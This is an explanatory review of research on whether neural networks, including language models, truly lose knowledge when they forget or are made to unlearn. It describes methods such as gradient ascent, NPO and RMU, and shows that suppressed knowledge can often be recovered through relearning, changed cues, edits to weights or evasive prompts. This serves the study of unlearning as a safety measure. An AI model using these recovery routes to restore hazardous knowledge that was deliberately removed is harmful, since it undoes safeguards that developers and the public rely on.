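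If forgetting shrinks the weights, the result is the opposite. Stone and Jupp (2008) proved in *Falling towards Forgetfulness* that when every weight in a linear network shrinks by the same proportion, relearning some associations makes the others worse on average. Shrinking keeps the weights in the right proportions to one another, but relearning only part of the material disturbs those proportions. Two kinds of decay-like unlearning can therefore give different results on the same test, even though neither trains the model on competing associations.

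### Unrelated training and changed cues

In interference theory, unlearning teaches the model a response that competes with the old answer, and later training can interfere with that response too. Fine-tuning on an unrelated subject, such as cookery or contract law, might weaken it and let the old answer return. We can't predict from interference theory alone whether this will happen, because the same fine-tuning could also weaken the old answer.

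If both scores in the example fall by half, from 5 and 9 to 2.5 and 4.5, recall of "1948" rises from 1.8% to 11%, but the model still prefers "1949". For "1948" to become the most likely answer, the competitor has to lose a larger share of its score than the original does. In the model by Paskewitz and colleagues, fear does not return if all weights decay at the same rate, so they let only safety associations decay. The competitor may also be more fragile in a language model, because unlearning is usually brief compared with the original training, but this needs testing.

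*Unicycling helps your French* (Stone and Harvey, 1996) described how networks can recover old associations by learning unrelated tasks. Stone and Jupp say this recovery is usually small and temporary. They also prove that, after random damage to a linear network, learning new associations restores the old ones less on average than relearning part of the original set.

Data that a person would consider unrelated to a forgotten fact can also be related to it for a model. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that similar sentence structure did more than a similar topic to restore forgotten answers, whereas in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) a memorised secret stayed suppressed during fine-tuning on background text. If a fact has been fully erased, unrelated data should never restore it, because they do not contain it.

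Changing the cue should help recall of the old answer if the competitor depends more on the original wording. Suppose "1949" gets 4 points of its score from the question and 5 from the format the developer used to train it. The model learned "1948" in many formats, so it scores 5 in all of them. In a new format, the score for "1949" drops from 9 to 4, and recall of "1948" rises to 70%. Extinction works similarly when a rat learns in one room that a tone is safe, then freezes when it hears the tone in another.

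If the model has lost the fact entirely, no rewording of the question should raise recall above that of a model that never learned it. If a new cue does raise recall above that level, the model still has the fact. This doesn't show that a competing answer was blocking it, because unlearning could have erased the link from one question to the fact while leaving the link from another intact.

### Why relearning speed is ambiguous

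Fast relearning in a model, like savings in people, can come from intact but blocked knowledge or from a faint trace. It is therefore evidence against full erasure but not against decay.

*A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures* (Groninger and Groninger, 1980) confirmed Nelson's finding that people show savings even for pairs they can neither recall nor recognise. Thirty-five students restudied such pairs once, along with new pairs made by shuffling forgotten numbers and nouns. They then recalled 38% of the old pairs and 25% of the new ones within eight seconds.

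Groninger and Groninger suggest that weak traces remained and that further study made them strong enough to recall. They also suggest that studying a pair again might remind students how they had linked its parts. A student who had connected 49 with "money" through the gold rush of 1849 might not think of the gold rush on the test but remember it on seeing the pair. The savings fit either partial decay or failed retrieval.

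In *Transcriptional Analysis of Savings Memory Suggests Forgetting is Due to Retrieval Failure*, Rosiles, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) compared relearning with first learning in *Aplysia*, a sea slug that becomes more sensitive to touch after electric shocks. If the memory had decayed, a reminder should trigger changes in gene activity similar to those that accompanied the first learning. The two patterns were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04, which favours retrieval failure over decay in this animal. A similar test for a language model could compare its weight changes during first learning and relearning.

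Slow relearning is ambiguous too, because an unlearned model could take longer than a never-learned one even though it still holds the fact. To draw level with a competitor that has a score of 9, "1948" must gain 4 points if it is intact, 7 if it has weakened to 2 and 9 if it has gone. A never-learned model has no such competitor to overcome. Deeb and Roger add that some methods deliberately make fine-tuning slower, which delays relearning without necessarily removing anything.

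Researchers also need to check that the model still works after relearning, because a model that gives the forgotten answer to every input would pass a test on the forget set without having recovered any knowledge. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares the relearning times of unlearned and retrained models. One of its unlearned image classifiers regained the forgotten class in four or five passes through the data but got every other class wrong.

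### Why the never-learned control matters

Held-out recovery is a stronger test than speed because the relearning data do not contain the answers. It still needs a never-learned control, since some facts can help a model guess others. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted*, use a model retrained from scratch as this control. The quantity of interest is

excess recovery = held-out accuracy of the unlearned model − held-out accuracy of the control

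with both accuracies measured after the same relearning. *UNO* (2025) makes a similar subtraction for image generators, although it counts how often they produce the forgotten class.

Suppose unlearning erased a set of facts and also trained "I don't know" as a shared competitor with a score of 9. Held-out recall would be about 0.01%. If relearning removed the competitor, recall would rise to 10%, which would look like a thousandfold recovery if compared only with the unlearned model's earlier score. But the control would also score 10%, so excess recovery would be zero, and the rise would reflect only the removal of the competitor. If the original associations had instead survived at full strength, recall would reach 94% and excess recovery would be 84 percentage points.

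The control also shows when the relearning data alone can improve a model's performance on held-out examples. Siddiqui and colleagues tested image classifiers on unusual pictures of aeroplanes. As they added more forgotten aeroplanes to the relearning data, the control improved somewhat on the held-out ones, but it did not improve when they used unusual pictures from all ten classes. They avoided typical pictures because the control already classified those almost perfectly, which left almost no room for an unlearned model to do better. Facts that a model could easily guess are poor material for a relearning test for the same reason.

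To avoid retraining a large language model, Deeb and Roger choose facts that should reveal little about one another, so that a model that never learned them would stay near chance on the held-out questions after training on the others. They check this with randomly generated birthdays. A model that had never seen any of them reached at most 31.2% on the held-out questions after this training, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. They then divide the unlearned model's accuracy after relearning by the original model's accuracy after the same training. This ratio doesn't fall to zero when knowledge disappears, because a model can still guess. If the original model scored 100% on four-option questions, a model that had lost all the knowledge would have a ratio of about 0.25.

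Excess recovery shows that the unlearned model kept information that the control never had. It does not by itself show whether a competitor blocked that information or random damage degraded it. The level of recall on independent held-out facts after relearning gives some indication, since relearning cannot teach those facts directly. Recall near the original 94% suggests that the associations are intact. If relearning has removed all the suppression, recall that levels off at 45% suggests that they were weakened.

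The predictions below assume that any competitor is shared across the forgotten facts and that relearning weakens it. The percentages come from the ten-answer example.

| Test | Competition, original intact | Partial weakening | Full erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training on the competitor | Recall falls further | Recall falls further | Recall falls below chance, but no knowledge remains to block |
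| Competitor removed | Full recovery (94%) | Partial recovery (45%) | Chance (10%) |
| Relearning some forgotten facts | Large held-out recovery, well above the control | Smaller recovery above the control; none or slight harm if the weights have only shrunk | No recovery above the control |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated data | Recovery if the competitor weakens more than the original | Limited recovery under the same condition | At most a return to chance |
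| Changed cue | Recovery if the new cue avoids the competitor | Limited recovery | No recovery above the control |
| Speed of relearning | Usually fast, unless the competitor is very strong | Some savings, which a competitor can hide | No savings compared with the control |

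## When neural networks forget in ordinary training, is the old knowledge erased?

The old knowledge is mostly not erased at first. A network that trains on new material can stop answering questions about the old material within a few dozen steps, yet retraining often shows that much of the old knowledge is still in the weights. Longer training does erase some of it. These losses show how new learning affects old learning when no one is trying to remove anything.

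### Catastrophic interference

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network to add. They started with the sums that involve 1, such as 1 + 3 and 7 + 1, and once the network made no errors, they switched to the sums that involve 2. After one pass through the sums with 2, it got only 57% of the sums with 1 right, and after two passes, 30%. McCloskey and Cohen named this catastrophic interference, and many researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting.

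They also gave a network an A–B, A–C task modelled on Barnes and Underwood's experiment. After the same amount of practice on the second list, people still produced about half of the old responses, while the network produced almost none. In 1990 Roger Ratcliff reported a similar collapse in networks that had to recognise items they had studied. Even one round of training on new items seriously damaged their recognition of the old ones.

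The sums interfere with each other because they share weights. Training on 2 + 5 changes whichever weights reduce the error on 2 + 5, and nothing in the procedure protects 1 + 5. McCloskey and Cohen's network learned all the sums when they came in mixed order, because each sum soon came up again and training repaired any damage to it. People don't need such constant repetition. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, points out that people forget old material gradually, whereas in these networks new learning "will effectively erase previous learning".

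"Erase" goes further than the evidence, since McCloskey and Cohen only counted how many old answers the network still gave.

### Savings in networks

Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, applied Ebbinghaus's method to the same problem. They rebuilt the adding network and saw the same collapse. The number of correct ones sums fell from 16 to an average of 8.6 after one pass through the twos and 2.8 after five. After 40 passes through the twos, they trained the network on a mixture of ones and threes. The threes were new to the network, so they served the same purpose as Ebbinghaus's unstudied lists.

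Over the first 25 passes, the network made fewer errors on the ones than on the threes. A fresh network learned the two sets with equal difficulty, so the advantage must have come from the earlier training. The paper's most striking result is that three passes of retraining took the ones from 12.5% correct to 86.3%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the network did about as well on the threes during the first five passes, so much of the gain would have happened even with sums it had never been trained on.

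Two years earlier, Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, had found what amounts to held-out recovery. They taught a network 100 random pairings of ten-digit binary strings, then damaged its performance by teaching it five more. When they retrained it on 50 of the old pairs, its performance on the other 50 at first improved almost as quickly. Retraining on only ten gave much the same result. The pairs were random, so the network could not have derived the missing ones from those used in retraining.

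A network with two weights and two associations shows why this happens. On a graph of one weight against the other, the combinations that give the right answer for the first association form a straight line. The second association has its own line, and a network that has learned both is at the point where the lines cross. Random damage moves it to some point on a circle around the crossing, and retraining on the first association then moves it straight towards the first line. From most points on the circle, that step also brings it closer to the second line, unless the lines are at right angles.

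In a large network, random inputs whose values average zero are nearly at right angles to one another, so retraining on one association does little to improve any other. Hinton and Plaut showed that the benefit to other associations does not shrink as the network grows if the input values lie between 0 and 1. Because none of these values is negative, the inputs point partly in the same direction, and correcting one association partly corrects the rest.

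Hinton and Plaut also gave each connection two weights, a slow one for lasting knowledge and a fast one that decays towards zero. During retraining, the fast weights cancelled the recent changes to the slow ones and the old associations came back. As the fast weights decayed, the newer associations returned. Both sets were available throughout, but the temporary fast weights determined which was accessible.

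Counting correct answers and timing relearning can lead to opposite conclusions about which network forgets less. In *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021) used four optimisers (rules for adjusting weights) to train networks to tell two kinds of image apart, then two other kinds, then the first two again. On handwritten digits, networks trained with RMSProp kept the most accuracy on the first pair, but those trained with plain gradient descent relearned it fastest. On pictures of clothing, accuracy on the first pair fell below 0.1% with all four optimisers, yet the networks differed in how quickly they relearned it.

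### Cheaper relearning and early recovery

Relearning also gets easier with repetition. Davidson and Mozer (2019), in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, taught an image network ten tasks in sequence, each a yes-or-no question such as whether a picture contains a red object. With each new task, they retrained it on all the earlier ones until it reached 95% accuracy on every task. The effort needed to restore an old task fell roughly as a power law, so each doubling in the number of training rounds cut it by about the same proportion.

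Part of that fall may reflect a general improvement, since the network also learned most of the later tasks faster than the earlier ones. But when Davidson and Mozer trained copies of the network on the new task alone, the more often a task had been retrained, the more slowly the copies lost accuracy on it.

Sometimes a model recovers forgotten material before it sees that material again. In *Reawakening knowledge* (2024), Yang, Jones and colleagues trained a language model with a billion weights on 100 news articles, one at a time, repeating the same sequence five times. During the second round, the model's predictions of the first article got worse until about the 60th article and then began to improve. By the time the first article came round again, the model had undone more than half of that round's forgetting. The recovery was stronger in larger models, and it did not appear when the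 researchers shuffled the order in each round.

The model never saw two articles together in one text, so it could not have learned their order from the text. Yang and colleagues found early evidence that the model comes to represent neighbouring articles in the cycle similarly. Training on one article then helps the model with both the article before it and the one after. A model's training history can therefore link texts that have no subject in common.

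### Spurious forgetting

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) use "spurious forgetting" to mean a drop in performance that does not reflect a loss of knowledge. They trained a language model from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, including their birthdays, universities and employers. They then taught it to answer questions about those people, and finally about 20,000 new ones.

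Accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of training on the new people. Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model at different stages, retrained each copy for one pass on questions about half of the original people, and tested it on the other half. Recovery on that other half was close to 100% for copies taken during the collapse and still 96% for those taken at the end of training, though the remaining 4% may have been real loss. As with Deeb and Roger's random birthdays, the retraining could not have supplied the answers.

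Zheng and colleagues explain the result by dividing performance into underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular kind of task. The first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the original question-and-answer training had, which suggests that they undid that training without affecting the model's knowledge of the biographies. Later steps changed the weights in different directions.

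Zheng and colleagues also prevented some of the damage. Keeping the model's lowest layers, which process the text first, fixed during training raised its final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%. Storing a fifth of the old data and mixing it into the new training raised accuracy to 77%.

But "task alignment" is a loose idea. Both rounds of training taught the model to answer the same kinds of question, so it isn't obvious why the second round would have undone the first.

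### Why old facts disappear together

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) offer a possible answer in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*. They also used invented biographies, but controlled which answers the old and new people shared. For each kind of fact, such as birthplace, they randomly split the possible answers in half. The 2,000 people in group 1 had answers from one half, and the 2,000 in group 2 had answers from the other. Once a model had learned both groups, they fine-tuned it on 500 new people whose answers all came from group 2's half.

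Recall of group 1 fell to 53% by step 30. It then climbed to 93% while the model kept training on the new people alone, and later fell to 75%. Recall of group 2 hardly changed during the initial drop. When the new people had answers from both halves, recall of the old facts declined only slowly.

Palit and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a much smaller network that they could analyse mathematically. In that network, a list of numbers called a key represents each question:

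k = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e

The part μ is the same for every question, and e is specific to one fact. Questions about birthplaces, for example, differ only in the person's name. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common.

The network multiplies the key by its weights to get an internal state, and then reads off a score for each possible answer. When it trains on a new fact, it changes the weights to correct that fact's state. The same weights process every other key, so the states of the old facts move too, in proportion to how much their keys overlap with the new one. The specific parts of two keys are nearly at right angles, so the overlap is close to α for every pair. Each old fact's state therefore changes at the rate

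change in state ≈ −α × average error of the new facts

The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old states move in the same direction at the same speed, and their relative positions hardly change.

The direction in which the states move depends on the new answers. At first the network spreads its guesses about the new people over both halves of the possible answers, but the correct answers all lie in one half. Training on each new fact therefore pushes the states towards that half, which also raises the scores of answers in that half when the network is asked old questions. Group 1's answers lie in the other half, so the answers with raised scores overtake them. If the new answers come from both halves, the pushes largely cancel out.

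This resembles the earlier example in which "I don't know" blocked 100 facts at once, and response-set suppression in people. The rankings of the losing answers support this reading. When the model recalled only 53% of group 1's facts, the correct answer still ranked first within its own half for 97% of them. In a simpler version of the model, recall fell to 12%, but the correct answer still ranked first within its half for 86% of the facts.

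### Why recall returns

The recovery depends on normalisation, a standard step in language models that rescales each internal state to a fixed length. Suppose the part of a state that is specific to one fact has length 1, and the shared shift adds a part of length s at right angles to it. After rescaling, the specific part has this fraction of the total length:

1 / √(1 + s²)

The figure is 100% with no shift, 71% when s is 1 and 32% when s is 3. As the shift grows, it masks the differences between facts.

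Early in fine-tuning, this shift reduces the network's error on the new facts. The network's guesses about the new people are confident and wrong, and the shift makes the specific parts that produce those guesses count for less. Once the network has learned about each person individually, the specific parts produce the correct answers and the shift interferes with them, so training reduces the shift. The same shift had also affected the old facts, so they become accessible again too.

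In simplified form, Palit and colleagues describe the growth of the shift as

rate of change of s ∝ σ · m(shared) − s · m(specific)

Here σ is the length of the specific part, which was 1 in the example. The two m terms measure how far the shared and specific parts favour the correct answers to the new facts over the network's current guesses. The shared term soon falls to nearly zero, because the shift can move guesses into the right half but cannot distinguish between the answers there. The specific term is negative while the guesses are wrong, which makes the shift grow. Once the network has learned the new facts, the term becomes positive and makes the shift shrink. Without normalisation, the specific term drops out of the equation, and recall of group 1 never returns.

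Recovery is incomplete partly because the shift shrinks in response to errors on the new facts. Once those errors disappear, any remaining shift persists.

Simple interference theory would not have predicted this recovery, because the same training that hid the old facts then uncovered most of them. But the new facts had different cues from the old ones, so this does not directly test what happens when two answers compete for one question.

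### The slower loss of individual facts

Because the specific parts of two keys also overlap slightly by chance, each new fact gives each old one a small, separate push in addition to the shared one. These pushes differ from fact to fact and nothing in the training reverses them, so they build up. Palit and colleagues call the result erosion and consider it the only truly catastrophic part of the forgetting.

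Erosion looks like ordinary interference between similar memories. When the small network got a group 1 fact wrong, it gave the answer to the most similar new fact twice as often as the answer to a random new fact. McGeoch and McDonald's volunteers likewise forgot more when the new material resembled the old. Group 2 largely escaped the collapse in this network but eroded steadily, because it shared its answers with the new facts.

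Palit and colleagues separated the two kinds of forgetting by removing the shift. In the biography model, they subtracted the average change in the answer scores from each old fact's scores. This raised recall at the lowest point from 53% to 99%, and only a slow decline remained. In the small network, removing the shared part of the weight change raised recall at the lowest point from 17% to 100%. After about 1,000 steps, it raised recall from 55% to 91%, and erosion accounted for the remaining 9%.

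Two other experiments show that preventing the collapse does not prevent the erosion. When Palit and colleagues blocked the shift at every training step, recall never collapsed, but it was 45% after 5,000 steps, compared with 51% without the block. They also tried repeating 16 of the 128 old facts during fine-tuning, much as Hinton and Plaut had retrained on a few old pairs. This raised the lowest recall of the unrepeated facts from 17% to 50%, but their final recall only from 54% to 62%. Repeating a few old facts counteracts the damage that all of them share but does little for damage specific to each fact.

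### The same test in a pretrained language model

Palit and colleagues then turned to OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights, already trained on ordinary text. It recalled 87% of 422 real-world facts. They fine-tuned it on one of two kinds of new fact, whose answers did not overlap with the old ones. The first kind concerned invented people, whom they randomly assigned real employers, cities and languages. The second concerned real but little-known products and their manufacturers.

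They could not average over the old facts as before, because the questions took many forms. Instead, they found the strongest direction in the change to each set of weights and removed it. As a check, they removed a random direction of the same size.

| New facts | Training steps | Old facts recalled | Strongest direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% |
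| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% |

Recall of facts about the invented people collapsed and then partly recovered on its own, while recall of facts about the real products kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact. Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to how much can be inferred from a name. A car's name suggests that its manufacturer is a carmaker, so the shared shift keeps helping with the new answers and training never reverses it. An invented person's name gives no clue to their employer, so the shift soon stops being useful.

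The products are the more worrying case for anyone trying to judge whether knowledge is gone. Removing one direction brought back most of the lost facts, but someone who tracked only the model's answers would have seen a steady decline with no recovery and might have taken it for erasure.

Removing that direction also reduced recall of the new product facts, from 100% to 66% after 400 steps. When the unedited model had reached 66% on the new facts during training, it recalled 72% of the old ones. The edited model recalled 79% of the old facts, so the edit did more than return the model to an earlier stage of training.

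Palit and colleagues tested only one pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B, and their two sets of new facts differed in more than how much the names revealed. They also expect recovery through normalisation to be weaker on real data than in their small network. The collapse may be more general, since it needs only similar questions and new answers that lie in the same region.

### Savings for a single fact

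Palit and colleagues never gave an old question a new answer. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, comes closer to the A–B, A–C design. The study used a language model with 1.5 billion weights, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 576 invented facts, such as that the element of a thing called Myrorak is zoridium. A fact could have one of three histories:

- In the learned history, the model learned that Myrorak's element is zoridium.
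- In the control history, it saw the words "Myrorak" and "zoridium" equally often, but never saw the two paired.
- In the wrong history, it learned that Myrorak's element is queltrium.

Each fact's history varied between training runs, so the comparison did not depend on some facts being easier than others. The model then trained on about 3,000 other facts without any reminders. After 100 steps, when forgetting was near its peak, Zhou taught the model the correct answer and measured how quickly it learned.

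The measure was the log-odds of the correct answer among the eight possible ones:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The formula uses the natural logarithm, so the unit is the nat. A gain of one nat multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7.

Over the early part of retraining, facts with the learned history gained an average of 0.177 nats more than facts with the control history. This multiplies the odds by about 1.19, which would raise a probability of 50% to 54%. The figure comes from 192 facts that Zhou had set aside for the final test, in a version of the experiment with only these two histories. A repeat with all three histories gave 0.170 nats.

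Zhou also converted the advantage into training updates. The model needed just under four updates to become 90% sure of a fact it had never seen. It reached that level about 0.7 of an update sooner with the learned history than with the control history, which is about 18% of the updates needed to learn a new fact.

Facts for which the model had previously learned a wrong answer showed no such advantage. They gained 0.002 nats less than the controls, which is effectively no difference. This is evidence against the idea that the model relearned faster merely because it had practised the question, though competition from the wrong answer could have cancelled out some benefit from practice.

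A more serious objection is that the forgetting was only partial. When retraining began, the learned facts were still about 0.4 nats ahead of the controls, a gap larger than the savings. Zhou measured each fact's gain from its own starting point and adjusted for the remaining difference in two ways. The savings stayed positive in all three training runs, though neither adjustment can remove every difference between the histories.

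Zhou tried to make the forgetting more complete by training the model hard on wrong answers, which would have been closer still to the A–B, A–C design. The gap shrank to about 0.09 nats, but only because the model had stopped working properly, so its savings could not have been very informative.

As in Palit and colleagues' experiments, the learned facts lost much of their lead over the controls during ordinary training, then regained some of it without being repeated. The savings stayed between 0.18 and 0.21 nats from step 50 to step 250. How well the model answered was therefore a poor guide to how much the earlier learning would help.

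These results come from one fairly small model, and relearning saved less than a single update. Zhou also retrained the model on the same facts that were tested. As with savings in human relearning, the result fits either a blocked association or a faint trace.

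## Do unlearning methods remove knowledge or train something over it?

Most unlearning methods suppress the old answer or train something over it, and researchers who examine the insides of the finished models usually find much of the original knowledge still there. Some methods alter the stored knowledge more than others, and a few seem to weaken the old associations considerably. But the common training objectives measure only a model's answers or its internal states, not whether the weights still carry the information.

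### How the methods work

Unlearning usually means fine-tuning a model towards two goals at once. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, write the quantity that training reduces as

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The retain loss is small when the model still answers questions from the retain set correctly, and λ sets how much that matters. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

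Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards. If p is the probability of the old answer, ordinary training reduces −log p, and gradient ascent reduces log p instead. In its plain form it has no retain loss, so it can damage everything else the model does. Gradient difference adds one. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, give its loss as

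loss = L(retain set) − L(forget set)

where L is the ordinary training loss. The minus sign means that training makes the model worse on the forget set while keeping it good on the retain set.

Both methods make the old response less likely without specifying a replacement. In the earlier example, where "1948" competes with nine other years, each step of gradient ascent lowers the score of "1948" in proportion to 1 − p. At a probability of 94%, the score falls by 0.06 times the step size, and at 1.8% it falls by 0.98 times the step size. The effect is strongest when the answer's probability is close to zero, and it never stops, because log p has no lowest value. The same step raises the score of every other answer in proportion to its current probability, so the most probable wrong answer gains most and can become a competitor by accident.

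Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adds a brake. If p₀ is the probability that the original model gave the old answer, then

forget loss = (2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

The loss depends on how far the answer has already fallen, and β sets how quickly the brake comes on. Compared with gradient ascent, the strength of the push is

2(p/p₀)^β / (1 + (p/p₀)^β)

This equals 1 at the start and, with β at 0.5, drops to 0.18 once the answer is a hundred times less likely. NPO still has no replacement response to train toward, so it too works by making the old response less likely.

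Training on wrong answers does install a competitor. The developer pairs each question in the forget set with a false answer and reduces

forget loss = −log p(wrong answer)

For classifiers, the equivalent is training on random labels. This is the only common method that gives the model a literal A–C list, and the old answer loses probability only because the new one gains it.

Many developers would rather have a model admit ignorance than state falsehoods, so they train it to answer "I don't know". That is also a competitor, but every question gets the same one. A popular version uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a technique for training a model to prefer one response over another. With q as the probability of "I don't know" and q₀ as its original value,

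forget loss = −log σ(β × [log(q/q₀) − log(p/p₀)])

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls if the refusal becomes more likely, if the old answer becomes less likely, or both. DPO can therefore install a competitor and push the old response down in the same step, in proportions that the developer does not control.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced with the WMDP benchmark, works on a model's internal states and ignores its answers. While a language model processes text, each of its layers turns one long list of numbers into another. RMU picks a layer and trains the model so that its state h on dangerous text approaches a random direction u, stretched to a length c:

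forget loss = |h − c·u|²

The retain loss is the squared distance between the new and original states on harmless text. RMU's formula doesn't refer to answers, so the method neither trains a competing answer nor targets a particular response. It scrambles the internal states so that later layers cannot use them. This suits hazardous knowledge, where the forget set consists of documents without questions.

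### A method built on interference theory

Ranjan, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Competition*, designed a method for image generators directly from the psychology of retroactive interference. They cite Jenkins and Dallenbach's sleep study and call the method SurgUn, pronounced "surgeon". An image generator of this kind starts with random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text prompt. To make it forget birds, SurgUn trains it to respond to the prompt "bird" with the noise predictions that suit unrelated things, such as candles, cheese and buildings. Ranjan and colleagues call these distractors and use a fixed set of 100. The loss is

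loss = log(error against distractors) − log(error against birds)

Each error is the average squared difference between the model's prediction for "bird" and the correct prediction for that kind of picture. SurgUn's distractor term trains in competing responses, like an A–C list with a hundred Cs, while its bird term pushes the old response down. Because the loss compares the two errors, it does not run off without limit as it does in gradient ascent. A prediction that is wildly wrong for both birds and distractors has a loss near zero, whereas one close to the distractors has a negative loss.

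Ranjan and colleagues update only one block of the network, chosen by testing blocks one at a time. Training nearly any block they tried could suppress a concept, but for most blocks it also damaged other images. So training can suppress a concept in a different part of the network from where it is stored.

SurgUn was tested on three image generators (Stable Diffusion v1.5, the larger SDXL, and SANA, which has a different architecture), using a benchmark of 20 objects and 50 artistic styles. With Stable Diffusion v1.5, a classifier failed to recognise the forgotten object in 95% of images, while the model still drew other objects correctly 93% of the time and styles 95% of the time. An older method, ESD, removed objects almost as well, at 92%, but the model then drew other objects correctly only 56% of the time and styles 44% of the time. When the target was a style, another method, SAeUron,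 removed slightly less than SurgUn but preserved more.

Prompts designed to evade the suppression brought back violent images in 6% to 18% of attempts with SurgUn, compared with 46% to 98% with four other methods. Some other methods replace the forgotten concept with one or two substitutes, while SurgUn's images are spread across about 30 classes. Ranjan and colleagues believe SurgUn is harder to evade because this spread leaves no stable way to recover the concept.

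Interference theory gives a reason to doubt that explanation, because it allows for scattered answers even when the memory is intact. In the ratio rule, only the summed strength of the competitors matters. A hundred competitors with scores of 4.4 each would block "1948" as well as the single competitor with a score of 9 did earlier. "1948" would still have a score of 5 and would be more likely than any one of them.

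The obvious test is to fine-tune the model after unlearning and see whether the birds come back. None of the paper's main experiments does this. The closest is a test of sequential unlearning, in which the model forgets up to six concepts in turn, but the main results average removal and retention together, so they cannot show whether an early concept returned. The omission matters because Ranjan and colleagues adopt an account of retroactive interference in which the original association gets harder to retrieve but is not erased, so a method that works as they describe should be reversible.

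### Small networks that researchers can read

In a large model, nobody can identify the weights that hold a particular fact. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues avoided this problem by using two-layer networks simple enough for their weights to be read directly (*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, 2026). Each network learned a logical formula, for instance one with 16 on-off inputs and four clauses. A clause is true when its four inputs are all on, and the network has to report whether any clause is true. After training, some neurons in the first layer have large positive weights on exactly the inputs of one clause, and others suppress false positives. Kodama and colleagues treated each clause as a concept and made the network forget one.

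Gradient ascent was tuned until the network missed the target clause completely but still detected the others. The cosine distance between the weights for that clause before and after, which is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles, was 0.000 for the clause-detecting neurons and 0.002 for the suppressing ones. A second method, which subtracts the weight changes that extra training on the clause produces, gave 0.004 and 0.017. The network's output no longer identified the clause, but its encoding of the clause had barely changed. Only distillation, in which a new network is trained on the old one's outputs for permitted material, gave distances near 1.

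Cosine distance ignores length, so a clause whose weights had all shrunk by half would also score 0. The result therefore rules out a rewritten encoding but not a weaker one. Kodama and colleagues leave to future work whether larger models behave the same way.

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied what happens when features share space, as they must in a language model. Their network compresses 16 input features into four internal numbers and then reconstructs the inputs. In the main experiment, two features, A and B, push the internal numbers in exactly opposite directions, so removing either direction would destroy both features. The researchers instead trained the output side of the network to stop reconstructing B and kept the input side fixed.

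The score for B measures how well its output separates inputs with B from inputs without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across 100 networks, suppression brought the score down to 0.505. Restoring a single number, the threshold for B's output, from a saved copy raised it to 0.815. The recovery was partial, since the restored output caught 35.5% of the inputs with B at a false-alarm rate of about 1%. It was also selective, whereas another change made B's output larger but left it responding more strongly to A than to B, with a score of 0.159, far worse than guessing.

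Samanta and colleagues point out that fixing the input side guarantees that B survives there. When they let the input side train too, B's contribution to the internal numbers shrank from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the threshold no longer helped. A simple classifier trained to find B in the internal numbers did little better than chance. A more flexible classifier still scored 0.722, compared with 0.931 before suppression, but a little added noise reduced its score to chance, so what remained of B was much closer to a faint trace than to a blocked memory.

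The cause of the shrinkage is surprising. Samanta and colleagues trained only the 15 other outputs, with no penalty on B at all, and B's contribution still fell to 0.0025. When they set B to zero in the training inputs, it stayed at 0.2. B is unrelated to the other features, so its presence in the shared space only adds error to their outputs. Under simplifying assumptions, the loss on those outputs is

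retain loss = loss without B + (variance of B / n) × vᵀHv

Here n is the number of outputs, v is B's contribution to the internal numbers, and H measures how strongly each direction of v affects the other outputs. Training reduces the second term by shrinking v in the directions that affect those outputs. The retain loss, which developers add to protect what they want to keep, did more to remove B than the penalty aimed at B.

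This resembles associative weakening, but it happened only when B was present in the inputs, so a retain set that contains nothing about the forgotten subject might not have this effect. Samanta and colleagues say their study does not establish that unlearning in language models works this way.

### Neurons that turn against an answer

For language models, researchers need indirect measures. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, estimated how much each neuron helps or hinders an answer:

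influence = h × ∂P/∂h

Here h is the neuron's activity and ∂P/∂h is how much the probability P of the answer would change if that activity rose slightly. A positive influence supports the answer and a negative one suppresses it. The positive influences should shrink if unlearning erases knowledge, and the negative ones should grow if it hides knowledge.

Yang and colleagues made two models with three billion weights each, Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5, forget the answers to about 33 questions on celebrities. They compared gradient ascent, gradient difference, DPO, NPO and RMU. In most cases, influences suppressing the answers grew by more than influences supporting them shrank. The researchers call the neurons responsible "spurious unlearning neurons" and describe unlearning as adding them, but it changes what existing neurons do and adds no new ones. With gradient difference, the supporting influences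 fell only in the last layers, while the suppression appeared mainly in the parts of the network that control which words attend to which.

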